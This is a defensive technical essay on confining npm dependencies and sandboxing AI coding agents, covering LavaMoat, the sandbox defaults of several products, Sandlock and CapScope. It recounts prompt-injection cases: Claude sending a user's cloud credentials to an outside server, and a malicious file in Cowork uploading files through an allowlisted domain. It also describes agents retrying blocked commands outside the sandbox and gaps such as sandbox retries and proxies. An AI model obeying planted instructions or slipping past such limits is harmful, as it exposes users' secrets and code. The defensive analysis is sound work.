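### Would least authority have stopped it?

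The week the news broke, Kate Sills of Agoric argued that the attack was entirely preventable. Attackers will sometimes gain control of a package, so developers should also limit what a compromised package can do. If Node.js had denied packages access to files and the network by default, somebody would have had to grant that access explicitly, and a request for network access from such a simple package would have looked suspicious.

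The argument depends on whether the packages had any honest use for the access that the attack needed. Each stage can be checked separately:

| Stage | Package whose code ran | What the attack needed | What the package's real job needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flatmap-stream, during the build | An environment variable, decryption functions and a way to run text as code | None of these |
| 2 | flatmap-stream, during the build | Reading and changing another package's file | No file access |
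| 3 | The barcode library, on the customer's device | Account data, the wallet's key functions and the network | An image to decode |

Copay therefore had no reason to grant any of this access, and withholding it at any stage would have stopped the theft. Arvanitis and colleagues also conclude that a tight sandbox around the single library would probably have worked. They doubt that a sandbox around the whole program would have helped, because the operating system cannot identify which package is trying to open a file.

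Ferreira, Jia and colleagues replayed this attack and two others on a modified Node.js that enforces permissions for each package (*Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*, 2021). They gave each malicious version the permissions that the previous version had needed, which was none in all three cases. The modified Node.js blocked all three attacks.

However, Copay would have had to confine the packages during the build as well as in the finished wallet. If it had confined them only in the finished wallet, the first two stages would have run unrestricted. Its protection would then have depended on how tightly it confined the barcode library.

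The replay also assumed that an honest earlier version existed. In the real attack, flatmap-stream was a new dependency, so its author could have requested file access from the first release. Someone would then have had to notice and refuse the request.

### Hardened JavaScript

JavaScript already has some of the properties that a capability system needs. Van Cutsem, in *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, points out that code cannot forge references to objects and that functions can keep their variables private. The host, such as a browser or Node.js, also provides nearly all access to the outside world through named objects and modules. Code that never receives those objects and modules cannot open a file or contact a server.

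But all the code in a program shares the language's built-in objects and can change them. Van Cutsem gives the example of a module that replaces `push`, the method that adds an item to a list, for every list in the program. In the web shop, a helper package that pads text with spaces could do this to record every order the shop adds to a list.

Hardened JavaScript, the successor to Caja, is also known as SES. It is a subset of the language that prevents such changes, and developers can add it to an existing program as a package. npm's *SES* page describes three main parts:

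- Lockdown: The program calls `lockdown()` before it loads any untrusted code. This freezes the built-in objects, so no package can replace `push` or use these objects to leave messages for another package.
- Compartments: The program then creates a compartment, a separate environment for running code. Code in a compartment can do ordinary calculations but starts without any of the host's functions, so it cannot open files or connections. It also has no clock and no random number generator, because two packages could use either as a covert channel.
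- Endowments: The program passes the compartment the objects it needs. It first calls `harden()` on each one, which freezes the object and everything reachable through its properties, so that the recipient cannot alter it.

For the invoice job, a simplified version could look like this:

```js
lockdown();

const readTemplate = harden((name) => templates.get(name));

const pdfCompartment = new Compartment({
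  globals: { readTemplate },
  __options__: true,
});

pdfCompartment.evaluate(pdfCode);
```

Here `templates` is a table of invoice templates that the shop has already loaded, and `pdfCode` is the text of the PDF program. That program can request a template by name but cannot reach the table or the disk. `readTemplate` is a capability in the strict sense, which the shop made by narrowing its own access to files. A real package would need more setup, because it has several modules and must save the finished invoice.

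A compartment does not limit how long code runs or how much memory it uses, so a malicious package could still make the shop hang. The shop's programmer also has to choose the endowments carefully, because some objects, such as the table in this example, can still be changed after `harden()`. The programmer should keep the table private and pass a function that reads from it.

Code that ran before `lockdown()` could also have weakened the protection by tampering with the built-in objects. Three engineers from an outside company examined SES for four weeks in 2021 and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities. Most ordinary JavaScript runs under SES without changes, according to npm. The usual exception is code that tries to override a property inherited from a frozen object. Compartments are still at an early stage of standardization, so developers have to add them to JavaScript themselves.

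### A policy for each package

Few developers would write 31 compartments by hand. LavaMoat, a set of tools from the makers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, creates one for each package and reads the endowments from a policy file.

The shop's owner runs the program once with LavaMoat's `--autopolicy` option. LavaMoat scans all the dependencies and records in a file which built-in modules, global objects and other packages each one uses. The owner reviews this file and puts any corrections in a second one, which overrides the first. From then on, the owner starts the shop with `lavamoat` instead of `node`.

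A shortened policy for the invoice job, with invented package names, could look like this:

```json
{
  "resources": {
    "pdf-maker": {
      "builtin": {
        "fs.readFileSync": true,
        "fs.writeFileSync": true
      },
      "packages": {
        "pdf-maker>font-parser": true,
        "pdf-maker>fast-compress": true
      }
    },
    "pdf-maker>font-parser": {
      "globals": { "Buffer.from": true },
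      "packages": { "pdf-maker>font-parser>pad-text": true }
    },
    "pdf-maker>font-parser>pad-text": {},
    "pdf-maker>fast-compress": { "native": true }
  }
}
```

The PDF package may read and write files and load two other packages. The font parser may use one function for handling binary data, and the text-padding helper has no permissions. If a new release of the helper tried to load the file module `fs`, LavaMoat would stop it. In Van Cutsem's demonstration, a module tries to read a file of secrets this way, and the resulting error message includes the module's name and the access it requested.

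The names are long because LavaMoat identifies each package by its shortest path through the dependency tree. LavaMoat's *Using Policies* explains that this is a security measure, since an attacker could publish a package under the same name as a trusted one.

The policy can limit the PDF package to two file functions, but not to particular folders, so the package could still read the owner's SSH keys. Without network access, it would have trouble sending them anywhere.

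The shop can avoid this by opening the files itself. The policy restricts only the dependencies, so the shop's own code can read the templates and fonts, pass their contents to the PDF package and save the result. The package then needs no file access, so the shop can remove the package's two `fs` entries. This works only if the package accepts file contents in place of file names. If it does, a coding agent can easily write the extra code.

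Passing contents has its own risk, because Node.js keeps pieces of binary data in a shared pool of memory. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* warns that each piece exposes a reference to the whole pool. A font parser that receives a font this way might also be able to read customer data stored beside it. The shop can prevent this by turning the pool off at startup, though its program will run somewhat slower.

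Policies are also easy to get wrong. An owner might allow all of `fs` and then add a line that denies the function for writing files. LavaMoat does not support such exceptions, so the package could still write files. The owner has to list each permitted function instead.

### Why process-wide permissions are not enough

Deno, an alternative to Node.js, denies programs access to files and the network unless the user allows it. This protects the user from a program that should have no access at all, but Deno gives all code on the same thread the same privileges. Once the user lets a web shop connect to its database, a text-padding package that the shop imports can connect too.

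The `--permission` flag in Node.js has the same limitation. The version 20 documentation described module-based permissions, which controlled what third-party dependencies could load, but the version 26 documentation no longer lists them.

Process-wide permissions would not have protected Copay's customers. The build had to write files, and the finished wallet had to read keys and use the network, so Copay would have granted all the access that the attack used.

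They are more useful if the shop moves its PDF code into a separate process, as it would have to under Capsicum. Node.js has an audit mode that reports each forbidden action without blocking it, which helps to find the right settings. A program can also give up a permission it no longer needs, though files it has already opened stay open.

Node.js does not guarantee that it will contain malicious code, so the operating system should enforce the same limits on the process. LavaMoat complements process permissions because it can set separate limits for each package. It cannot restrict a package to particular folders, but process permissions can do this for the process as a whole.

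### How many packages need any access?

Per-package policies would achieve little if nearly every package needed files or the network. Ferreira and colleagues addressed this with a system of four permissions: network, files, other programs, and "all". A package needed "all" if it used language features that could bypass the system, such as running text as code. Every package also needed at least the permissions of the packages it imported.

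The researchers estimated the permissions for about 604,000 npm packages from February 2018 and found that 31.9% needed none and 58.7% needed "all", though most of the second group only inherited it from a dependency. Checking permissions slowed 20 test applications by 0.2% on average. The researchers had also tried wrapping every package in a membrane, which Miller proposed for revoking access, but this slowed programs by 20% or more and they had to adapt many existing packages.

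A newer study, *Defensive Capability Analysis for JavaScript Libraries* (Xu and Møller, 2026), found that many more packages need no access. Xu and Møller built a tool that reports every sensitive operation a package may perform, and they call these operations capabilities. Reading a file counts as a capability whichever file it is and however the package got access to it, so the term does not mean an unforgeable reference here. Their capabilities also include writing files, using the network, starting programs, running text as code, loading modules whose names are computed at run time, and collecting information such as the user's name or certain environment variables.

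The tool has to cope with code that hides what it does. Xu and Møller describe a malicious package that contains no suspicious calls. It passes specially prepared data to a popular, harmless package, which turns the data into a working function. The harmless package is a confused deputy, and a scanner that ignores dependencies would miss the attack. GPT-5.2 also missed it when the researchers gave it the code but not the file that contained the data.

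The tool combines two methods:

1. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, follows each sensitive object through the program. If the code stores the file module in a variable and later calls its read function, the tool reports the line with the call. If the code passes the module somewhere the tool cannot follow, the tool reports every operation that the module makes possible.
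2. A small guard runs along with the program and blocks three unusual features of JavaScript that would let code reach sensitive objects without the analysis noticing.

As long as the guard is running, the tool reports every sensitive operation that a package performs. It also raises some false alarms. Based on samples checked by hand, an estimated 70.2% of its reports were correct. Reports about reading files were almost always right, but those about code that might run text as a program were often wrong. The analysis took under 20 seconds for 99% of packages, including their dependencies.

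The study took the 10,000 most-downloaded npm packages and kept the 5,685 not meant for browsers. Adding their dependencies and counting each package once gave 9,082 packages, of which 72.9% used no sensitive operations. The share falls to 59.4% when each of the original packages is counted together with its dependencies. This figure is fairer to compare with the 31.9% from 2018, which also included dependencies. The difference is weak evidence of how packages have changed, because the older system put far more language features under its "all" permission.

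If the 31 invoice packages were typical of those 9,082, about 23 would use no sensitive operations and could run in compartments with empty policies. The owner would have about eight left to review, including the PDF package and the one with native code. The 31 may not be typical, since PDF software handles files and compressed data more often than most software does. But even if somewhat fewer than 23 used no sensitive operations, most of the 31 could still run with empty policies.

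The researchers tested whether the guard breaks legitimate software by running the unit tests of 3,682 projects with it switched on. It rejected tests in 67 of them, leaving 98.2% compatible. Most of the rejections came from testing and development tools, and one test-coverage tool caused 29 of them. A coding agent may meet such failures more often than the shop's customers because it runs tests constantly.

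The evaluation also included 1,311 malicious packages supplied by the security company Socket. Static analysis found sensitive operations in 1,309 (99.8%), and the guard blocked the other two. The tool also reports sensitive operations in about 40% of the popular packages when it includes their dependencies, so 99.8% is not its accuracy as a malware detector. A reviewer can use it to choose which packages to examine, but still has to decide whether each operation is legitimate. The collection also contains only malware that somebody had already caught.

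Google's Capslock, released in 2023, does a similar job for the programming language Go. It follows the function calls in a package and its dependencies and lists the sensitive operations they can reach. It only reports these operations, so a developer needs another tool to block them.

Such reports are particularly useful when a package changes. Ferreira and colleagues followed the 100 most-depended-upon npm packages and their dependencies through 2018. Of the 5,042 updates they recorded, only 27 needed more permissions than the version before. A developer could closely examine so few updates, and an update carrying an attack like the one on event-stream would probably be among them.

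### Where confinement fails

One of the invoice packages contains native code, which does not follow the rules of JavaScript. The policy entry `"native": true` lets the package load this code. The code can then do anything that the shop's process can do, however strict the other 30 entries are. The owner can replace the package with one written in JavaScript or move it into a separate process that the operating system confines.

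Halltari and Obici's *Supply chain attacks* reports flaws in LavaMoat that a malicious dependency could have used to escape the tool's restrictions. A mitigation for one of them came out in under two days.

A policy that LavaMoat generates from malicious code permits whatever the scan finds that code using. LavaMoat's guide warns that the first policy provides no security until somebody reviews it. New lockfiles have the same weakness. If an agent installs a malicious package and then generates the policy, the package's network access will appear in the policy as one more line.

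Hidden code makes the result harder to predict. A scan of the malicious flatmap-stream could not have read the encrypted stages, so it would not have listed the file access they needed. But it would probably have detected the package's use of `process`, an object that contains the environment variables. In current versions of Node.js, `process` can also load other modules, including the one for files. A policy that allowed the whole object could therefore have failed to block the attack. LavaMoat advises reviewers to narrow such entries, for example to `process.env`.

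Packages can also work together. Xu and Møller found two malicious packages that collected information but had no code for sending it. Each called a function that another package was supposed to put in a shared place. Separate compartments make this harder because each has its own global object, but a policy that lets one package import the other can reconnect them. A reviewer therefore has to read the list of permitted imports as well as the list of permitted functions.

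A package is hardest to confine when it needs the same access that an attacker would abuse. The shop's database driver needs the database password, customer records and network access. If an attacker takes it over, no policy can stop it from copying those records without breaking the shop, though limiting the addresses it can contact would help. Such packages also change often. In the 20 applications that Ferreira and colleagues studied, 86% of updates were to packages that needed the "all" permission, and only 6% to packages that needed none. Confinement therefore works best for the many small helper packages, so reviewers can focus on the few that need broad access.

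### After the agent has finished

A coding agent may spend ten minutes adding PDF invoices, but the 31 packages could remain in the shop for years. A sandbox around the agent protects the owner's laptop during those ten minutes. The packages then run outside that sandbox, on a build server that may hold publishing credentials and on the live server, which has the customer database.

The event-stream attackers relied on this kind of delay. Their code did nothing on most developers' machines, waited for a release build and stole keys only on customers' devices. An agent that had installed the package in a sandbox and run the tests would have seen every test pass. Even a complete record of what the package did during the session would have shown little more than a failed attempt to decrypt some data.

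A policy file is part of the project, so it can stay with the packages. If the owner's build and live servers both start their programs through LavaMoat, the text-padding helper has no more access there than it had on the laptop. The policy also applies to later releases of the helper, so if an attacker takes over the package and adds code that contacts a server, LavaMoat will block the connection unless somebody has changed the policy.

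If a server starts the shop with plain `node`, the policy file has no effect and all 31 packages regain the full access of the process. The build needs the same protection, since event-stream did its damage there, before the wallet ran. An agent that adds a dependency should therefore update the policy and check that the build and live servers enforce it. As with install scripts, someone other than the agent should approve each version of the policy before the servers use it.

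## How do present coding agents sandbox the code they run?

A LavaMoat policy only limits packages in programs started through LavaMoat. An agent also runs compilers, git, test programs and scripts it has just written, many of which are not JavaScript. Coding agents therefore run whole commands inside a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces, whatever command the model generates.

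### Four kinds of boundary

The lightest boundary is a process sandbox. The kernel of the developer's own operating system refuses certain requests from a command and from every program that command starts. macOS has a built-in framework for this, Seatbelt, which checks requests against a profile. Linux has several tools that agents combine:

- Bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only or missing. It can also give the command a private network space with no connection to the outside.
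- Landlock lets an ordinary program give up access to files and network ports, for itself and for everything it starts.
- Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel.

A container, such as one created by Docker, uses many of the same kernel features but starts with its own set of files, so the developer's home folder is absent unless someone mounts it. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles system calls before they reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host.

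The startup times in the table are approximate figures from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which compares these options for use on a developer's workstation.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What an escape would take | Startup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | The kernel, and often most of the developer's files | A flaw in the kernel, or a permitted file or service that leads outside | 30 ms |
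| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The kernel and any connected folders | A flaw in the kernel or in the container software | 300 ms |
| gVisor | The host kernel, but only behind gVisor's own | A flaw in gVisor, and usually a second one in the host kernel | 200 ms |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker, a minimal type) | The hardware, the hypervisor and any connected folders | Usually a flaw in the hypervisor | 100 ms |

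An agent can start dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of 300 milliseconds for each would be noticeable. A container or virtual machine that keeps running for the whole session has this delay only once, but then all the commands share that container or machine. Anthropic recommends gVisor or a separate virtual machine for anyone who needs protection against kernel flaws.

A program can sometimes escape a sandbox without exploiting a flaw. For example, Docker accepts commands through a local socket, and a sandboxed program that may use this socket effectively has access to the whole host, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation. The products themselves have also had flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists patched vulnerabilities in container software and coding agents, as well as successful attacks on Claude Code,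 Codex and Cursor at a 2026 hacking contest.

### What the products allow by default

Vendors often change their defaults, so the table shows what commands could do according to the documentation on each date. It assumes the user has turned on the sandbox in Claude Code and the Copilot command-line tool.

| Agent | Reading files | Writing files | Network | When the sandbox blocks a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
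| Claude Code, October 2026 | Almost the whole computer, including credential files | The working folder and a temporary folder | No domains at first; a new one needs approval | The agent may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after approval |
| Codex on the developer's machine, June 2026 | Almost the whole computer | The workspace, including temporary folders | Off | Codex asks for approval to go outside the sandbox |
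| Cursor, November 2026 | The whole computer, including SSH keys | The workspace and temporary folders | Denied unless listed | The agent may rerun it outside after a second model reviews the request |
| Copilot CLI, November 2026 | The project, plus selected system and developer-tool folders | The working folder, git data, temporary folders and some caches | Internet on, local network off | Copilot may ask the user to approve a retry with broader access |

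Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a user who never runs the `/sandbox` command relies on permission rules and prompts. Codex's is on by default. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and OpenAI says elsewhere that the default mode can read files "almost anywhere". GitHub released the Copilot sandboxes as a public preview on 2 June (GitHub, 2026).

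Gemini CLI, which Google plans to retire, kept its work inside the project folder by default when the Nx attack occurred in August 2025. Google's Antigravity CLI has a terminal sandbox that users can enable in its settings. Vayghan's *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents* reports that this sandbox blocks internet access unless the user allows it.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let commands read nearly everything but restrict the network to keep stolen secrets from being sent out. The Copilot CLI instead hides most of the home folder and leaves the internet open. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, sandboxed commands can still read package managers' settings by default, including any access tokens stored there. A malicious install script could therefore copy the shop owner's npm token and send it out. The owner can prevent this by turning off access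 to developer tools or by listing the only hosts that commands may contact.

The other products also have stricter settings. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes an option, available since version 3.23, that limits reads to the workspace and a list of approved paths. Claude Code can block chosen files, but it has no built-in list of credential files, so the owner has to name each one or block the home folder.

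A project's settings can also loosen some of these limits. Unless a company administrator has set the list of allowed domains, Cursor combines the domains in the project's settings file with those in the user's own, so a cloned repository can add a domain that the user never chose. Claude Code ignores project settings that turn off file restrictions, but it accepts some others that loosen limits unless the user or an administrator has locked them.

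GitHub also offers a Copilot agent that runs on GitHub's machines. According to GitHub, in August 2026 the agent's firewall allowed connections to the package registries of popular programming languages by default. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed change that gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command tool, so an install script that runs during the machine's setup can contact any server.

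### When a command fails

Installing packages is a common reason for a sandboxed command to fail, because it needs the network and may write to caches outside the project. In all four products in the table, a failed command can be retried without the sandbox. If the shop's owner approves such a retry for `npm install`, any install scripts that the project allows run with the owner's full access.

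An approval can also cover more than the owner expects. In Claude Code, an owner who writes a rule approving all `npm` commands without a prompt also approves retrying them outside the sandbox. The strict sandbox mode setting turns off these retries. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* warns that in the Copilot CLI, a command that runs outside the sandbox may also receive real passwords and tokens that the sandbox would have hidden.

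A sandbox can also fail to start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. Claude Code then runs commands unsandboxed by default, whereas the Copilot app refuses to run them. Refusing is safer for an owner who may not notice a warning.

Coding agents can do some things outside their sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Its hooks and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) run with the user's full access. But the Copilot CLI runs MCP servers inside its sandbox by default.

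### Three patterns at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic described three ways it contains its Claude models. It chose among them partly based on whether the user could judge what the agent was about to do.

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session and it has no access to the user's computer, which limits both the damage the code can do and its usefulness. Claude Code runs on the user's machine in a process sandbox, and the user decides whether to allow exceptions. Anthropic expects developers to understand shell commands well enough to make these decisions, but users get so many requests that they stop reading them carefully.

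Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, uses a virtual machine because most of its users cannot judge shell commands. The machine can access the folder that the user selects and a folder of Claude settings, but no other files on the computer. Access to files can be read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting.

Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. No program outside had the authority to grant an exception, so even a persuasive prompt could not lead to one. But Cowork did not work at all when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside, but the code that the agent executes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Companies complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual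 machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which is less useful than watching events as they happen.

A sandbox matters even when the model does what it is asked, as a test in February 2026 showed. A researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so they didn't look unusual to the model. Blocking either access to the file or the upload would have stopped the theft. Claude Code's default sandbox leaves that file readable, so under that default only the network limit could have stopped it.

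### Data leaving through an approved domain

Network limits can fail even when the sandbox works as designed. Cowork must contact `api.anthropic.com` to reach the model, so Anthropic put that domain on Cowork's egress allowlist, the list of destinations that sandboxed code may contact. Someone outside Anthropic then reported an attack that used only that domain.

A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's file service. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the upload through because its destination was on the list. The files ended up in the attacker's account, although no code had escaped from the virtual machine.

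Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as "a capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, its earlier view, because the entry opens every function that code can reach at that domain. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` had meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. The word "capability" is used loosely here, since an allowlist entry is not an unforgeable reference and every process in the sandbox can use it without being given one. The attack is a real case of code that brings its own authority, as a package does when it contains its author's access token.

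Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because, at the servers, Cowork's requests are indistinguishable from those of any other customer's program.

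This narrows access from everything at a domain to the functions available to one session of one user. But it works only for services whose credentials the proxy can check, and the proxy has to read traffic that is normally encrypted. Claude Code's standard proxy checks the hostname that a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that code might exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Cursor also matches only domains and network addresses.

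Anthropic found that the established parts of its products, including gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor, had been dependable. The allowlist proxy it had written itself was the part that failed.

### What access to a registry grants

An agent that installs packages needs access to a registry. Cursor's documentation includes `registry.npmjs.org` in its examples of domains to allow, and GitHub's firewall allows it by default. However, npm accepts new packages at the same address it uses to serve existing ones. One of the 31 invoice packages could contain a token for its author's npm account and use it to publish the shop's files as a new package, while the proxy would detect only traffic to the registry.

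Removing the owner's npm token from the sandbox would not prevent this, because the package comes with its own. Limiting the connection to certain web paths, as GitHub's firewall can, wouldn't help much either, because npm uses the same path to describe a package and to receive a new version of it. The two requests differ in their HTTP method, the word at the start of a web request that indicates the action wanted. Downloads use GET and publishing uses PUT. A proxy that reads the requests and passes only GET would let the agent install packages but not publish them. It would need an exception for npm's check for known vulnerabilities, which sends the registry a list of installed packages.

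Access can also be limited in time. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can list the hosts that one command needs, and a second model reviews the list and the command. If the model approves, only that command can use the listed access, and only while it runs. For example, the agent could list the npm registry for `npm install`, and the invoice tests that follow could not reach it. This is closer to a capability than a permanent allowlist entry is, because the access belongs to one command and ends with it. During the installation, though, every install script the project allows can also reach the registry.

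None of these limits affects what the registry sends back, so a GET request can still download a malicious package. If a separate installer fetches packages before the agent runs any code, as in the two-phase design, the sandboxed commands do not need access to the registry.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents code inside it from copying them. Anthropic recommends running a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the access key to each outgoing request, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code's cloud version handles git this way, which keeps git credentials and signing keys outside the sandbox.

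On a developer's own machine, Claude Code and the Copilot CLI can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real token. The local proxy replaces the placeholder with the token when a request goes to an approved host. The Copilot CLI does this by default for git and for GitHub's command-line program. In Claude Code, the owner has to set it up and should name the hosts for each token. If the owner names none, the proxy supplies the real token to every domain on the allowlist.

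This stops a package from stealing the token but not from using it. Any program in the Copilot sandbox can send the placeholder to GitHub, and the proxy will authenticate the request as the owner. The Nx malware could therefore probably still upload data through its victims' GitHub logins, although it would find fewer secrets in the sandbox. The proxy is a confused deputy because it adds the owner's authority to a request without any information about which program sent it or why.

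A token with fewer rights limits the damage malicious code can do by using or stealing it. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's keychain, a protected store for passwords, and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer rights for that session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own login. For the invoice job, a suitable token would let the agent push changes to one branch of the shop's repository and would expire when the task ends. A malicious package could still use it to add harmful code to that branch, but the owner would have a chance to find the code before merging.

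### Sandlock

Most of these products apply one set of rules to a whole session. Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, can give each command its own rules and change them while the command runs.

Sandlock's threat model assumes that the sandboxed process may run an attacker's code or read an attacker's data. It also assumes that the kernel, Sandlock's supervisor program and the harness that starts it can be trusted. Sandlock does not aim to stop attacks on the kernel, covert signals through shared hardware or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines instead for services where hostile customers share a machine.

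Sandlock divides its rules by when it can decide them. If a rule is known in advance, such as which folders a command may write to, Sandlock hands it to Landlock or seccomp and the kernel enforces it. If a decision depends on what the program does, the kernel pauses the request and passes it to the supervisor. Suppose a package tries to connect to a server:

1. The kernel pauses the request and notifies the supervisor.
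2. The supervisor copies the destination address from the program's memory and compares it with the allowed destinations.
3. If the address is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address. Another part of the program therefore can't swap in a different address after the check.

Sandlock can also send web traffic through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path of each request. The proxy could allow GET requests to the npm registry and refuse PUT requests, for example. For the proxy to read encrypted traffic, the sandboxed programs must first trust its certificate. The harness can tighten the rules during a run, for example by cutting off the network when `npm install` ends and the tests begin. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until somebody accepts or discards them.

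In tests on one Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. A command that only printed text took about 6 milliseconds in total under Sandlock and roughly 44 times as long under Docker. The database Redis handled about 75,500 write requests per second without a sandbox, 75,200 under Sandlock, and about 76% of the unsandboxed rate under Docker. Connections that the supervisor handles are slower because it processes every message. A short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but the added time is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

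The evidence for its security is thinner. Ten checks of its rules gave the expected results. In one, a command could not read a folder outside its permissions. The checks covered normal operation, and nobody tried to break out. Node.js, Python and pytest all ran once they had access to their temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng have not yet tested a wide range of development tools.

### How close do these sandboxes come to least authority?

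A sandbox removes a lot of ambient authority. If the shop's owner turns on Claude Code's sandbox and allows no domains, the 31 packages can no longer change files in other projects or contact an attacker's server. These settings would have stopped the Nx malware and Miasma from uploading to GitHub, as long as nobody approved the connection or a retry outside the sandbox.

Inside the sandbox, however, all code has the same access. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that code generated by an agent can use the files, credentials and network available to its environment. The same applies to the packages the agent installs. A sandbox for the whole session must allow everything that any command in the session needs. The test program needs to read the whole project and write its results, so the font parser can do both too, although it only needs the contents of a font file.

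Write access to the project is especially hard to contain, because people later run the project's files outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings, git hooks and shell startup files in the working folder, and Codex makes the project's `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only. But an agent must be able to edit the shop's source code, so a malicious package can edit it too, including the checkout code that later runs on the live server.

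These sandboxes also grant access by name, as Tymshare's file system did, instead of passing open files. A path that starts in an approved folder can lead to a file outside it if the path includes a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. Anthropic advises developers to follow such links before checking whether a path is allowed.

It is hard to say how much more protection capabilities would give in practice. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers have almost never compared isolation and capability designs on the same benchmark.

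Smaller sandboxes would bring the products closer to least authority. At 5 milliseconds each, a harness could give every command its own sandbox and allow network access only for the installation, not the tests. Wang and Zheng also connect commands into pipelines, in which one stage can read private data and the next receives only what the first passes on. The PDF code could run as one of these stages, with access to the templates, the fonts and the output folder. But all 31 packages would still load into one Node.js process and share its access, as they would under Capsicum.

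## Can the harness give an agent capabilities instead of standing access?

The sandboxes in today's coding agents mostly give every command in a session the same access. The harness could be more selective, because it carries out each tool call and can record which agent proposed it and for which part of the task. Instead of standing access, which lasts the whole session whether or not the agent needs it, the harness could give each agent a short list of permissions for its current job.

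Current products do little to replace standing access with capabilities. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that a coding agent might cause, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identifies who could cause each one in three products. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent could cause 318 of these outcomes on its own, and the helper agents it started had the same authority. OpenCode's planning mode removes the file-editing tool but leaves the shell, so it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the mode for writing code. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, and it allowed only 76.

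### CapScope

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which extends the open-source harness Pi to give each agent its own permissions. They define a capability as a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a scope predicate, a test that the arguments of a tool call must pass. This is a looser use of "capability" than Miller's, because the harness keeps the pair in a table and the language model never holds it.

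For a file, CapScope resolves `..` and symbolic links, then checks whether the path lies inside a certain folder. For a shell command, it splits the command into parts and checks that each part either begins with approved words or only reads and navigates. A permission for `pytest` therefore covers `pytest tests/test_auth.py` but not `pytest && curl`, unless the agent also has a permission for `curl`.

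Three rules determine how agents get and use these capabilities:

1. Mint creates authority. Before any agent opens a file, a separate call to a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code in the harness checks this prediction, turns it into a ceiling for the whole task and freezes it.
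2. Derive narrows authority for a sub-agent, which handles one part of the task. The agent that delegates the work proposes a set of capabilities. The harness keeps a proposed capability (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (e, φ) such that φ accepts everything φ′ accepts, and drops the rest.
3. Invoke checks each tool call. The call runs only if the calling agent's own set contains a capability with the right type of effect and a predicate that accepts the arguments. Otherwise the harness refuses, and the model receives the refusal as text.

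Only the first rule adds authority, so every permitted call traces back to a decision the harness made before the agents read any file text an attacker could have planted. If the owner later approves something extra, that counts as a new mint. An attacker might still hide an instruction in a file name, a case Bouras and colleagues did not test.

The main agent, called the orchestrator, can pass on permissions that it cannot use itself. For example, it may have only read access but give a sub-agent write access from the ceiling. This is useful because the orchestrator reads a lot of untrusted text, and instructions planted in that text cannot make it edit files directly.

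The weak point is predicting what access a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that in AuthBench, a test of this skill, frontier models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't. CapScope's ceiling prevents later text from widening the predicted access, but it can't correct a bad prediction.

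### What happened in 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. An orchestrator planned the repair, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the code and a verifier ran the tests again. The researchers planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, the agents' instruction file, a skill file, a comment in the source code or the test output. The instruction asked for an action that looked ordinary but that the repair didn't need, such as running a utility from the project.

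They ran every combination of task and hiding place three times under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
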